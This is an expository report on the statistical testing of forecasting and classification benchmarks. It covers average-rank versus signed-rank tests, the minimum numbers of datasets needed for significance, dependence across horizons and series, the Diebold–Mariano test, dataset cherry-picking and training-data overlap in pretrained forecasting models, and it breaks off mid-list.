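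In a larger experiment, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues kept four classifiers fixed and added every possible set of four from the remaining 19, giving 3,876 pools. The p-values for the six pairs of fixed classifiers were the same in every pool, but the Holm correction produced four different patterns of significant pairs, which occurred in 123, 680, 1,197 and 1,876 pools.

Other methods have a more limited effect on corrected Wilcoxon tests than on average-rank tests. Adding a method doesn't change the existing uncorrected p-values, but the correction must then cover more comparisons, so a significant difference can become non-significant. The reverse can happen only if the study also requires a significant Friedman test first. Without that requirement, a researcher cannot create a significant difference by adding weak variants, but could add similar methods to support a claim that a new method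 is "not significantly worse" than the best. Reporting the uncorrected p-values lets readers correct for only the comparisons that interest them.

Pairwise results may also not form a consistent order. Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2017), in *Simulated Data Experiments for Time Series Classification Part 1*, use Holm-corrected signed-rank tests instead of the Nemenyi test. They note that, among three methods, the one with the worst average rank could be significantly worse than the second-best but not the best. This pattern did not occur in their results, but a critical difference diagram cannot easily show it.

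Pairwise results can even form a circle. Suppose three methods finish in the order A, B, C on 20 datasets, B, C, A on another 20, and C, A, B on the last 20. A beats B on 40 of the 60 datasets, B beats C on 40, and C beats A on 40. The sign test gives a p-value of about 0.013 for each pair, so all three differences are significant after the Holm correction. Yet every method has an average rank of 2. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports that majority comparisons failed to give a coherent ranking of real language models across three measures of performance.

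A diagram that uses signed-rank tests for its bars usually still places the methods by average rank, so their order depends on which methods are compared. In one example from Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, replacing one weaker classifier with another moves the classifier DrCIF from behind InceptionTime to ahead of it.

Public forecasting leaderboards show the same effect. Sikder and Pillutla replayed 226 updates to four leaderboards and found 43 cases, across 31 updates, in which two top-ten entries changed order under rules based on ranks or win rates, although neither entry had changed. In one GIFT-Eval update, the addition of three entries changed the average ranks of three existing ones from 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85 to 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15, reversing their order. Adding a near-copy of an existing entry, with every error multiplied by 1.000001, would change the order of GIFT-Eval's top ten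 in 42 of 128 cases. Reversals like these affect methods with very similar average ranks, so they are a reason to give small gaps little weight.

### When the Nemenyi test is still useful

The Nemenyi test uses one threshold, the critical difference, for every pair of methods in the table. *Autorank* (Herbold, 2020) describes a program that chooses and runs such tests automatically, and gives an example with six classifiers on 20 datasets, where the critical difference is 1.686. Naive Bayes has an average rank of 2.750, random forest 2.850 and a decision tree 4.525. The decision tree is therefore significantly worse than naive Bayes (a difference of 1.775) but not significantly worse than random forest (1.675). A reader can check the other 13 pairs in the same way. Signed-rank tests have no equivalent threshold, so checking them requires either the p-value for each pair or the full error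 table.

The Nemenyi results are also always consistent with the order of the average ranks. If A is significantly better than B, A is also significantly better than every method ranked below B. Like the sign test, the Nemenyi test doesn't require comparable errors or symmetric differences.

These properties suit a competition or review in which the organisers fix the pool in advance and want to know how each method performs against it. In the first example, B has a win rate of 62.5% against the other four methods and A has 25%. This is a real difference in performance against the pool, even though neither is better in a direct comparison. The critical difference is still only a rough guide, because it assumes that all the methods are interchangeable.

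The Nemenyi test and the Holm correction both control the family-wise error rate, so correcting for multiple comparisons is not by itself a reason to choose Nemenyi. *Benchmarking ML in ADMET predictions*, a study of ways to represent molecules in drug research, nevertheless chose it because its calculation includes the number of methods. More accurate p-values do not remove the dependence on the pool of methods either. In *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017) replace the large-sample approximation with an exact calculation, but the ranks still come from all the methods.

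### The multiple comparison matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose replacing the critical difference diagram with a matrix in which each cell compares two methods. A cell contains the mean difference in performance, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and the p-value from a signed-rank test. The matrix orders the methods by their mean performance. Each cell depends only on the two methods it compares, and each mean depends only on its own method, so adding or removing a method does not change the comparisons between the others or their order.

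The matrix below compares three methods from Bhambu and Dey's RMSE results in this format. A positive difference means the row's method has the lower mean error, and the three counts are its wins, ties and losses.

| | Transformer (mean 0.0098) | XGBoost (mean 0.0223) |
|---|---|---|
| **DPE (mean 0.0078)** | +0.0020; 8/0/0; p = 0.008 | +0.0144; 6/0/2; p = 0.15 |
| **Transformer (mean 0.0098)** | | +0.0125; 3/0/5; p = 0.71 |

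The cells show conflicts that a single ranking would hide. For example, the Transformer has a lower mean error than XGBoost but wins on fewer datasets, and the signed-rank test gives almost no evidence of a difference between them. A study that proposes a new method can show only the rows that compare that method with existing ones.

The p-values in the matrix are not corrected for multiple comparisons. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argue that a proper correction would have to count every version of a method that researchers tried and discarded, which is not feasible. They also doubt that p-values from familiar benchmarks predict results on new data, because researchers develop their methods on those datasets. They therefore treat the p-value as a description of how strongly two sets of results differ.

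However, the matrix prints p-values below 0.05 in bold by default, and readers may take these as established differences. In the comparison of five classifiers, the p-value for H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime is 0.0489, which appears in bold but would not be significant after the Holm correction for ten pairs. The matrix omits this correction to keep each comparison stable, so readers have to account for false positives themselves.

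Ordering forecasting methods by mean performance also brings back the problems of averaging raw errors. A geometric mean of errors relative to a fixed baseline reduces these problems, and it too doesn't depend on which other methods are in the pool. When Sikder and Pillutla applied such means to the leaderboard histories, no two methods with unchanged results switched order. Because one dataset can still dominate such a mean, they recommend reporting, for each comparison, the largest share of the variance that comes from any one source.

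A ranking can still be manipulated in other ways even if the order of two methods doesn't depend on which others are in the pool. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put it in first place. For 4,507 language models on 24 tasks, the median was 22 tasks when the ranking used win rates and 13 when it used mean scores, which don't depend on the pool.

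## How many datasets are needed to detect a difference?

Testing each pair of methods separately prevents the other methods from affecting that pair's p-value, but it requires more datasets than many forecasting studies have. Below a certain number of datasets, a signed-rank test cannot give a significant result, however large the differences between the methods.

### The smallest possible p-value

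With n datasets and no zero differences, there are 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs under the null hypothesis. The result is most extreme when one method has the lower error on every dataset, which gives T = 0. Two patterns do this, one for each method, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

| Datasets | Smallest p-value | Largest T with a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | none |
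| 6 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 13 |

With five datasets, a method could halve the other method's error on every one and the difference would still not be significant at 0.05. Larger margins would not help, because winning on every dataset gives T = 0 regardless of their size. If the software drops zero differences, more datasets are needed. For example, two zeros among eight datasets leave six differences to rank, which raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.0078 to 0.031.

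The normal approximation can give a p-value lower than any the exact test can produce. When one method wins on all five datasets, for example, the approximation without a continuity correction gives 0.043, which looks significant.

### The minimum after a correction

The Holm correction first compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, and if that p-value is larger, no difference is significant. The smallest two-sided p-value the Wilcoxon test can give with n datasets is 2/2ⁿ, so finding any significant difference requires 2ⁿ to be at least 40m.

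| Comparisons (m) | Example | First threshold | Datasets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One pair | 0.05 | 6 |
| 3 | All pairs of 3 methods | 0.017 | 7 |
| 6 | All pairs of 4 methods | 0.0083 | 8 |
| 10 | All pairs of 5 methods, or 10 methods against a control | 0.005 | 9 |
| 21 | All pairs of 7 methods | 0.0024 | 10 |
| 45 | All pairs of 10 methods | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 55 | All pairs of 11 methods | 0.0009 | 12 |
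| 1,081 | All pairs of 47 methods | 0.00005 | 16 |

The minimum number of datasets rises slowly, by one each time the number of comparisons doubles. Reaching the minimum makes a significant result possible but doesn't make it likely. With ten comparisons and nine datasets, the first significant difference requires one method to win on every dataset. With ten datasets, the better method can lose once, but only where the difference is the smallest of the ten.

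### The p-values in Bhambu and Dey's study

Bhambu and Dey compare DPE with ten other methods on eight datasets, one fewer than ten comparisons require. These are the p-values they published:

| Compared with DPE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| COBRA | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Highway-LSTM | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| AdaBoost | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GRU | 0.07 | 0.5 |
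| Hybrid-LSTM | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LSTM | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| XGBoost | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| PaDPE | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The missing digits matter for AdaBoost's p-value of 0.05 on RMSE, which could be on either side of the usual threshold. Two of the printed differences tie, so the exact p-value is either 0.039 or 0.055, depending on the unrounded errors. If the study truncates its p-values, only 0.055 would be printed as 0.05. GRU's p-value of 0.5 on MAPE is probably a mistake, since the printed errors give 0.15.

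DPE beats k-NN and the Transformer on all eight datasets under both error measures, so both comparisons have the smallest p-value possible with eight datasets, 0.0078. This is still above the first Holm threshold of 0.005, and the corrected p-value is 10 × 0.0078 = 0.078. If DPE had also beaten both methods on a ninth dataset, both differences would have been significant.

The uncorrected p-values are still informative. A reader who had decided before seeing the results to compare only DPE and the Transformer could use the p-value of 0.0078 without correction. Four of the ten p-values for RMSE are clearly below 0.05, whereas ten true null hypotheses would produce at most 0.5 such values on average. However, all ten comparisons use DPE's errors. If these eight datasets happened to suit DPE, all the p-values would tend to be lower, so four low values are weaker evidence than they would be if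 the comparisons were independent.

The p-values do not support the study's claim that its methods "outperform all state-of-the-art comparative models". Even without a correction, the differences from XGBoost, LSTM, Hybrid-LSTM and GRU are not significant on either measure. Comparisons can also have the same p-value when the advantages differ in size. The mean RMSE of k-NN is 2.8 times DPE's and the Transformer's is only 1.25 times DPE's, but both comparisons have the same p-value because it is the lowest the test can give with this number of datasets.

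Tests based on average ranks don't have this minimum, because they also count the possible orders of the other methods. Each comparison therefore depends partly on the rest of the pool. With eleven methods and eight datasets, the Bonferroni–Dunn test requires a gap of about 4.7 places from the control for significance. By the published average ranks, DPE is significantly better than k-NN, COBRA and Highway-LSTM, but not the Transformer, which is 4.4 places behind, even though DPE beat it on every dataset. The test's normal approximation is also rough with eight datasets.

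### Significant results from seven datasets

A paper with few datasets can still run tests with a large n. In *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues (2020) study models that learn from many series at once. They group similar series, train a separate model on each group, and average the forecasts from several such groupings. The 2021 revision compares 47 models using Holm-corrected signed-rank tests.

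The study describes its tests as using mean errors on seven datasets. Its 47 models form 1,081 pairs, so any significant result would require at least 16 datasets. Yet the study reports that twelve models were significantly better than the univariate benchmarks, which fit each series separately. This is impossible with seven datasets, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.016 and the first corrected threshold is about 0.00005. The first version of the paper described the same procedure for 44 models and five datasets, too few for a significant signed-rank test even without a correction.

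The most likely explanation is that each series served as an observation. The seven datasets contain 5,396 series in total. Godahewa and colleagues left out an eighth dataset, the monthly data from the M4 competition, because its size would have dominated the results. That reason makes sense only if series were the observations. M4 would have been only one of eight datasets, but its 48,000 series would have made up 90% of all the series.

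If so, the study had ample data to find significant differences, and the objection to Bhambu and Dey's table doesn't apply. But the results concern performance on a typical series from this collection rather than on a typical dataset, and just over half of the series come from two of the seven datasets. The top-ranked model has a lower mean error than the exponential smoothing benchmark on only four of the seven. With three losses, a signed-rank test on the seven datasets could not have given a p-value below 0.22. Whether the thousands of series count as separate pieces of evidence depends on how closely related they are.

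### How the chance of detection grows

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference. It depends on the number of datasets and on how large one method's advantage over the other is relative to its variation between datasets.

The table below shows the chance of a two-sided p-value below 0.05, without a correction, when method A truly has the lower error on 80% or 65% of datasets. The calculation assumes that the datasets are independent and the differences follow a normal distribution, so these percentages correspond to mean differences of 0.84 and 0.39 standard deviations. The signed-rank figures are approximate for eight or more datasets.

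| Datasets | Sign test, 80% wins | Signed-rank test, 80% wins | Sign test, 65% wins | Signed-rank test, 65% wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 26% | 26% | 8% | 8% |
| 8 | 17% | 47% | 3% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 64% | 9% | 19% |
| 20 | 80% | 93% | 25% | 35% |
| 30 | 94% | 99% | 36% | 51% |
| 50 | 99% | over 99% | 51% | 74% |

The sign test loses power as the number of datasets rises from six to eight, because in both cases it reaches significance only if one method wins on every dataset, and winning on all eight is harder than winning on all six. The signed-rank test gains power because, with eight datasets, it can reach significance even if the better method loses narrowly on a few.

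An 80% chance of detection takes about 14 datasets for the larger advantage and nearly 60 for the smaller one. Halving the mean difference relative to its spread roughly quadruples the number of datasets needed. Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number further. With 20 datasets and ten comparisons, the larger advantage has about a two in three chance of passing the first Holm threshold, compared with a 93% chance of passing a single test.

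Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. With six datasets, a result is significant only if one method wins on all six, so the better method appears to always win even if its true win rate is 65%. A significant result can also favour the worse method. If A truly wins on 55% of datasets, it has a 2.8% chance of winning on all six and B has a 0.8% chance, so almost a quarter of the significant results would favour B.

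### When thousands of series make small differences significant

When n is very large, the test can detect differences too small to matter. Demšar's rule of thumb for the sign test is that a method needs about n/2 + √n wins to be significantly better. The required win rate is therefore 50% plus 1/√n, which is 60% for 100 datasets and 51% for 10,000 series. With 5,396 series, a win rate of about 53% would be enough even after correcting for 1,081 pairwise comparisons.

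Suppose method A's error is typically 0.1% lower than method B's, and the percentage difference between them has a standard deviation of 5 points across series. A then has the lower error on 50.8% of series. With 30 series, a signed-rank test would find a significant difference barely more often than if the methods were equal. It would find one about half the time with 10,000 series, and 98% of the time with 42,840, the number in the M5 competition. These figures assume the series are independent. Few companies would change their forecasting system for a 0.1% improvement, even if it were statistically significant.

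*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* applies the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares forecast errors over time, to forecasts of a marketplace's sales. No method is significantly better than the company's existing one on the 126 errors for the market total, but 19 of 24 methods are significantly better on the 66,068 errors for individual customers. The study concludes that on a large enough panel "statistical significance stops carrying information".

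The larger n only partly explains this change, because the forecasting problem also changed. The existing method has the second-lowest error among 19 methods on the market total, where the fluctuations of thousands of customers largely cancel out, but it ranks 23rd of 25 on individual customers. The study also averaged the error differences across customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. The 19 methods that had been significantly better than the existing one were still significantly better, so this result does not depend on having tens of thousands of observations.

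Another problem with large samples is that two tests can both give clear results but favour opposite methods. LightGBM, for example, has a better mean rank than the existing method but a worse pooled error. It has the lower error on 65% of the 11,516 customer forecasts, far more than a sign test would require for significance, but the Diebold–Mariano test significantly favours the existing method (p = 0.0096).

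Average-rank tests depend on n in the same way, because the critical difference is proportional to 1/√n. In this study it is 0.92 places when each customer contributes one forecast period, and 0.37 when the test uses all the complete results, about six times as many. A large sample still gives a more precise estimate of the difference and makes lucky results less likely. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a method appears to beat the naive forecast on a random walk, a sufficiently large dataset should show that the improvement was due to chance.

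### What non-significance means with few datasets

When a small study finds no significant difference, a confidence interval shows which differences are still plausible. If the eight datasets were an independent sample, DPE's six wins over XGBoost would give a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 97% for DPE's true win rate. That range is consistent with XGBoost being better on most datasets or with DPE being better on nearly all of them.

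Demšar describes an extreme case in which A beats B on all 1,000 datasets, but the difference is not significant on any of them. Chance could explain any one of these wins, but not all 1,000. Treating each non-significant result as a tie would discard overwhelming evidence that A is better.

When significance is impossible, as in Bhambu and Dey's comparisons after the correction, a non-significant result gives no information about the methods, because the number of datasets and comparisons guaranteed it. Researchers can check for this before running any forecasts by comparing the smallest possible p-value, 2/2ⁿ, with the first threshold, 0.05/m. If the p-value is too high, they can add datasets or test fewer pairs. With eight datasets, Bhambu and Dey could have chosen in advance to compare DPE with up to six rivals, which would have raised the first threshold to at least 0.0083. The differences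 from k-NN and the Transformer would then have been significant if both methods were among those chosen.

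## When do datasets, series and horizons count as separate evidence?

The signed-rank, sign and Friedman tests assume that the rows of the error table are independent. If the methods do not differ, knowing which one won on one row should not help predict which one won on another. When rows are related, n overstates the evidence and the p-value is usually too small.

Suppose method A has the lower error on all four datasets in a study. The two-sided signed-rank p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125. If the researcher enters each dataset twice, A wins on all eight rows and the p-value falls to 2/2⁸ = 0.0078, although the study has no new information. The test treats all 256 patterns of signs as equally likely, but the two copies of a dataset always have the same sign, so only 16 patterns can occur. With duplicates, the p-value is below 0.05 if one method wins on every dataset or loses only on the dataset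 with the smallest difference. Four of the 16 patterns meet this condition, so the test would give a significant result for interchangeable methods 25% of the time.

Researchers rarely enter exact copies, but many studies contain rows that partly repeat each other.

### One dataset at several horizons

Many benchmarks use the same dataset at several horizons and count each combination as a separate task. Shchur and colleagues list 36 tasks from nine datasets for LTSF, a common benchmark for long horizons, and 97 tasks from 55 datasets for GIFT-Eval. They argue that reusing datasets this way creates correlated tasks and adds little insight. Even the 55 datasets may overlap, since Sikder and Pillutla count only 28 in GIFT-Eval. The higher count probably includes hourly and daily versions of the same data as separate datasets.

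Suppose a study uses G datasets at m horizons each, and the differences between two methods at any two horizons of the same dataset have a correlation of ρ. The mean difference is then about as precise as if it came from

Gm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent rows. For nine datasets at four horizons with ρ = 0.8, the 36 rows are worth about 11. A test of the mean difference that assumed 36 independent rows would produce a false positive almost 30% of the time instead of 5%.

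In *RI-Loss*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2025) train five forecasting models once with mean squared error (MSE) and once with RI-Loss, which adds a term intended to stop the models from fitting noise. They compare the ten methods on eight datasets at four horizons each. They define N in the Friedman test as the number of datasets, which is eight, but their reported critical value of 1.9135 is correct for N = 32, the number of dataset-horizon combinations. For N = 8, it would be about 2.03.

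Whether n is 32 or eight hardly matters for the Friedman test itself, because the study's test statistic is above 235. The choice matters more for comparisons between individual methods, since the Nemenyi critical difference for ten methods is 2.39 places if n is 32 and 4.79 if n is eight. DLinear, a simple linear model, ranks first on the published MSE figures when trained with RI-Loss, with an average rank of 1.72. It is significantly better than six of the other nine methods if n is 32, and four if n is eight. With either n, no model differs significantly from the same model trained with RI-Loss, which is the study's main comparison.

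A signed-rank test can make that comparison directly. With RI-Loss, DLinear has a lower MSE on 27 of the 32 rows, a higher MSE on four and the same MSE on one. Three of the four rows with a higher MSE, and the tied row, come from a single electricity consumption dataset. The table gives p-values for three ways of counting observations.

| Observations | Difference in MSE | Log ratio of MSE |
|---|---|---|
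| 32 combinations of dataset and horizon | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 8 datasets, averaged over horizons | 0.15 | 0.016 |
| 5 sources, with four related datasets combined | 0.63 | 0.13 |

With one figure per dataset, the result is significant only on the log scale. The two scales disagree mainly because of an exchange-rate dataset, where RI-Loss lowers DLinear's error by up to 23% at the three shorter horizons but raises it by 29% at the longest. The error at the longest horizon is much larger than at the others, so it dominates a plain average, whereas averaging log ratios weights all four horizons equally.

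The last row of the table combines four datasets from ETT, a collection of measurements from electricity transformers between July 2016 and July 2018. Two are hourly and two have a value every 15 minutes. The 15-minute datasets have exactly four times as many time steps, which suggests they record the same transformers in finer detail. Combining all four is probably too strict, because different transformers still provide some separate evidence. It also leaves only five observations, too few for a signed-rank test to reach the 0.05 level.

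### Overlapping windows and related series

Test windows can also overlap. A study with 300 days of test data and a 30-day horizon can fit ten non-overlapping windows. Moving the forecast origin forward one day at a time produces 271 windows, but neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days, so a single unusual week affects the errors in dozens of them.

The datasets in Bhambu and Dey's study are related. The Dow Jones index tracks 30 large US companies and the S&P 500 tracks 500, and both datasets cover the same dates. The five Australian electricity datasets all cover December 2022. The study used a tenth of each for testing, and test data usually come from the end of a series, so all five results probably depend on about the last three days of the month. A heatwave or public holiday on those days could affect several states at once.

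Related data do not always make the tests misleading, because the tests compare the methods' errors with each other, and an event that worsens both forecasts equally doesn't change the difference. XGBoost beats DPE on the Dow Jones but loses to it on the S&P 500, so these two rows don't simply repeat each other. The tests can mislead when something the rows share favours one method. DPE beats XGBoost in all five states, which may be because it is better in general, or because it suits half-hourly electricity data or the conditions in those three days.

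A stricter test would treat the study as three groups: Bitcoin, US share indices and Australian electricity. If the two methods are interchangeable, swapping their names across whole groups gives 2³ = 8 equally likely patterns instead of 256. DPE's eight wins over the Transformer then have a two-sided p-value of 2/8 = 0.25 instead of 0.0078. This test is valid for any dependence within a group if the groups are independent, but it can never give a significant result with only three groups because 0.25 is the smallest p-value possible.

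### Giving related rows the right weight

The simplest way to handle repeated horizons and windows is to average the errors over them before testing, so that each dataset contributes one figure per method. If errors grow with the horizon, the researcher can average log ratios instead of raw errors to stop the longest horizon from dominating. Averaging hides cases where one method is better at short horizons and another at long ones. To detect these cases, the researcher can run a separate test for each horizon, with one row per dataset, and correct for the number of tests.

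Another option is to choose one realistic horizon for each dataset. Shchur and colleagues do this for most of *fev-bench*, for example using 168 steps for hourly energy demand and 30 for daily retail sales. As a result, few of its tasks share the same data.

When several datasets come from the same source, the researcher can average the results within each source or keep each source's rows together in the analysis. One way to keep them together is to swap the methods' names by group, as in the example above. Another is to use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, and draw whole groups instead of single rows. The researcher should define the groups before seeing the errors, because different groupings can lead to different conclusions.

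### Series, datasets and points in time

Whether observations are independent also depends on the study's aim. Hewamalage and colleagues write that researchers can rank methods for each step of the horizon, each series or each dataset, depending on the amount of data. This choice also changes the question that researchers can answer with the test.

| Question | One observation | Common source of dependence |
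|---|---|---|
| Does A tend to beat B on other series of this kind? | A series within one dataset | Events that affect many series, such as holidays |
| Does A tend to beat B on new forecasting problems? | A dataset | Repeated horizons, shared sources |
| Is A more accurate than B on this series over time? | A point in time within one series | Overlapping forecasts, lasting conditions |

A retailer choosing a method for its own 10,000 products would want the first kind of test. A significant result would be good evidence about similar products in the same shops, although a national holiday or a recession could affect all the series together. The result would be little evidence about forecasting electricity demand, because all 10,000 series come from one forecasting problem.

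Ranking each horizon step separately adds more rows, but those rows are usually closely related. A forecast that is too high for Tuesday is often also too high for Wednesday, especially if the method missed a change in the level of the series.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The standard test for comparing two forecasts of one series over time is the one Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It starts from a loss function L, such as the squared or absolute error, and calculates the difference in loss at each point in time:

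dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ)

The null hypothesis is that the expected value of dₜ is zero. For T forecasts at a horizon of h steps, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(σ̂²/T), where σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁).

Here d̄ is the mean of the loss differences, γ̂₀ is their variance and γ̂ₖ is their autocovariance at lag k, which measures how strongly differences k steps apart vary together. The quantity σ̂² estimates the long-run variance. In large samples, a value of DM beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level.

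The statistic is a t-statistic that allows for autocorrelation. If the loss differences were independent, their autocovariances would be close to zero, and σ̂² would be roughly their ordinary variance. Positive autocorrelation increases the long-run variance and moves the statistic towards zero. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes positive autocorrelation as typical in macroeconomic studies.

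The sum stops at lag h − 1 because h-step forecasts made h or more periods apart do not overlap. The error in a forecast made in January for April reflects any surprises in February, March and April. It shares two months of surprises with the error in a forecast made in February for May, but none with the error in one made in April for July. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, explain that the errors of the best possible h-step forecasts, judged by squared error, are uncorrelated beyond lag h − 1.

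Suppose a study makes 100 monthly forecasts with a three-month horizon. The loss differences have a mean of 0.2, a variance of 1, and autocorrelations of 0.6 at lag 1 and 0.3 at lag 2. Treating the differences as independent gives a test statistic of 0.2/√(1/100) = 2.0 and a p-value of 0.046. Using the long-run variance, 1 + 2(0.6 + 0.3) = 2.8, reduces the statistic to 1.20 and raises the p-value to 0.23.

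The original test can be unreliable in small samples. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation, uses a common correction that multiplies the statistic by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T)/T]

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) applies the same factor to inflation forecasts with 204 to 208 observations. At a 12-month horizon, the correction would reduce the statistic by about 6% with 204 forecasts and by almost half with 24.

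σ̂² can also be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) report in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that this happens frequently with multi-step forecasts in samples of realistic size. Some estimators avoid negative estimates by giving less weight to autocovariances at longer lags.

Coroneo and Iacone note that in large samples the Diebold–Mariano test is valid even when forecast errors are not normal, or are correlated over time or between the two forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues, by contrast, describe the test as assuming normally distributed data. The test mainly requires that the loss differences be stationary, meaning that their average level and pattern of variation do not change over time, and that the dependence between them fade quickly as they get further apart.

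Coroneo and Iacone show that as that dependence gets stronger, the test first becomes less able to detect real differences. Beyond a certain point, it can no longer distinguish equal forecasts from unequal ones, and it often gives significant results when there is no real difference.

Simple benchmarks can cause this problem because their errors tend to persist. Coroneo and Iacone compare a statistical forecast of euro area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%. When inflation stays above 2% for a long time, the constant forecast is too low month after month. The test finds no significant difference between the two forecasts, even at short horizons, where the constant forecast is less accurate. A good forecast can therefore be harder to distinguish from a poor benchmark than from a competitor that is nearly as good. Coroneo and Iacone suggest checking the loss differences for this kind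 of persistence with a unit root test before relying on the result.

### Choosing datasets that suit a method

Even independent datasets can mislead if the researcher chooses them after seeing the results. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) studied how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's apparent rank. They compared seven classical methods and six neural networks on 13 datasets by their count, though their table lists 14. They measured error with symmetric MAPE, which divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value. For each subset size, they ranked all the methods and looked for the datasets that gave each method its best rank.

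Roque and colleagues found that by choosing the four datasets most favorable to each method, they could make 46% of the methods (6 of 13) rank first and 77% (10 of 13) finish in the top three. With three datasets, the figures rose to 54% and 92%. Studies of the models they review typically used three to six datasets. Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six reduces the risk of wrongly identifying a method as the best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three with six.

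Methods with uneven results benefited most from the selection of datasets. The neural networks Informer and TCN ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth on individual datasets, but Informer could come first on a selection of five datasets, and TCN on a selection of six. Each then ranked above NHITS, another neural network, which tied with the classical method ETS for the best median rank across all the datasets.

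These percentages show what a researcher could report, not how often researchers choose datasets this way. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and a method counts as a possible winner if it comes first in at least one of these selections. Roque and colleagues also use "cherry-picking" for unrepresentative selections made by chance, so the term does not always imply intent to mislead.

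### Why a p-value cannot correct for the selection

A p-value is valid only if the results did not influence which datasets entered the test. Suppose a researcher compares their own method with an interchangeable one on 13 independent datasets. Their method has a 71% chance of winning on at least six. If it does, and the researcher reports only six of those wins, the signed-rank p-value is 0.031. That calculation is correct for the six published rows, but readers cannot tell from those rows that the researcher left out seven other datasets.

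Correcting for the selection would require knowing every dataset the researcher tried, and a reader who had the results for all of them could test them all instead. There are 1,716 ways to choose six datasets from 13, so a Bonferroni correction for every possible choice would lower the threshold to about 0.00003, and a Wilcoxon test on six datasets can never produce a p-value that small.

Averaging over horizons does not stop a researcher from selecting favourable datasets and then analysing them correctly. Using more datasets makes this selection harder, but only if the researcher reports results for all of them.

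Choosing the datasets before running the methods solves this problem. Unfavourable results then stay in the table, and the p-value again describes what chance could produce on the chosen datasets. Researchers should also fix the horizons, the error measure and the rule for failed runs in advance, because each could otherwise be chosen to favour a method. Those who cannot run a full benchmark can use a subset chosen by its organisers. For example, Shchur and colleagues provide a fixed set of 20 tasks that roughly preserves the rankings from all 100.

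Even with a fixed list of datasets, researchers can tune their methods to familiar ones, and pretrained models may have seen the test data. The datasets may also be unrepresentative. By Shchur and colleagues' count, *fev-bench* has 26 energy datasets and five on nature, whereas TIME, another forecasting benchmark, has four on energy and 16 on nature. A method particularly good at forecasting electricity demand could rank higher on *fev-bench* than on TIME, even though neither collection was chosen to favour it.

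## What do these tests show about current forecasting models?

Many current forecasting models are large models that developers train once on a huge collection of series. Users then apply these pretrained models to new series without fitting them again. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that Google's newest pretrained model, released on 31 August 2026, has the best average rank among such models on GIFT-Eval, *fev-bench* and TIME. These benchmarks use existing data, so a model can have a low error because it forecasts well or because its training data included the test data.

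### Training data that overlaps with the test data

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) identified 401 datasets used by 22 pretrained models. Only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. One collection of Australian electricity demand data was used to train two of the models and to test two others on supposedly unseen data. Copies of a dataset are hard to spot because repositories rename, rescale and resample them. In documented cases, overlap between training and test data improved test scores by more than 50%.

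A model can also benefit from training on a related series that covers the test period, even if it never saw the test series. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the German DAX index through the COVID-19 crash of 2020. If it then forecasts the S&P 500 over the same months, it can reproduce a crash that nobody could have predicted from earlier data.

No test in this report corrects for memorised datasets, because each test counts a win on one like any other win. Suppose two models are equally good, but one has trained on six of the 20 datasets in a comparison and always wins on those. It needs 15 wins for significance in a sign test, so it has to win on only nine of the other 14, and the chance of that is 21%. With 40 datasets, 12 of them in the training data, the chance of a significant result rises to 43%. Adding datasets therefore makes a false conclusion more likely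 here, although it usually protects against lucky results.

In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) considers public benchmark scores increasingly unreliable for this reason. He advises organisations to compare methods on their own data, using several forecast origins.

### Thirteen methods on data from 2026

*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, published in September 2026, tries to avoid the overlap by testing only on observations from 1 January 2026 onwards. It compares 13 methods:

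- Four are classical methods fitted to each series: the seasonal naive forecast, AutoETS, AutoARIMA (which predicts from past values and past errors) and Theta, the winner of the M3 competition.
- Three are machine learning methods trained on each dataset: LightGBM, LSTM and N-BEATS, another neural network.
- Six are pretrained: TimesFM-2.5, TimesFM-3, Chronos-2, two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, and Moirai-2.

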